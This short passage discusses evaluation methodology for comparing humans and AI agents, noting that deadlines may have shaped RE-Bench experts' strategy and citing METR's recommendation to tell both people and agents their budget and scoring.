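Even full records can't show what people or agents would have done under different instructions. A different deadline, for example, can change their strategy, as it may have for the RE-Bench experts. METR's note recommends telling both people and agents their budget and how they will be scored.
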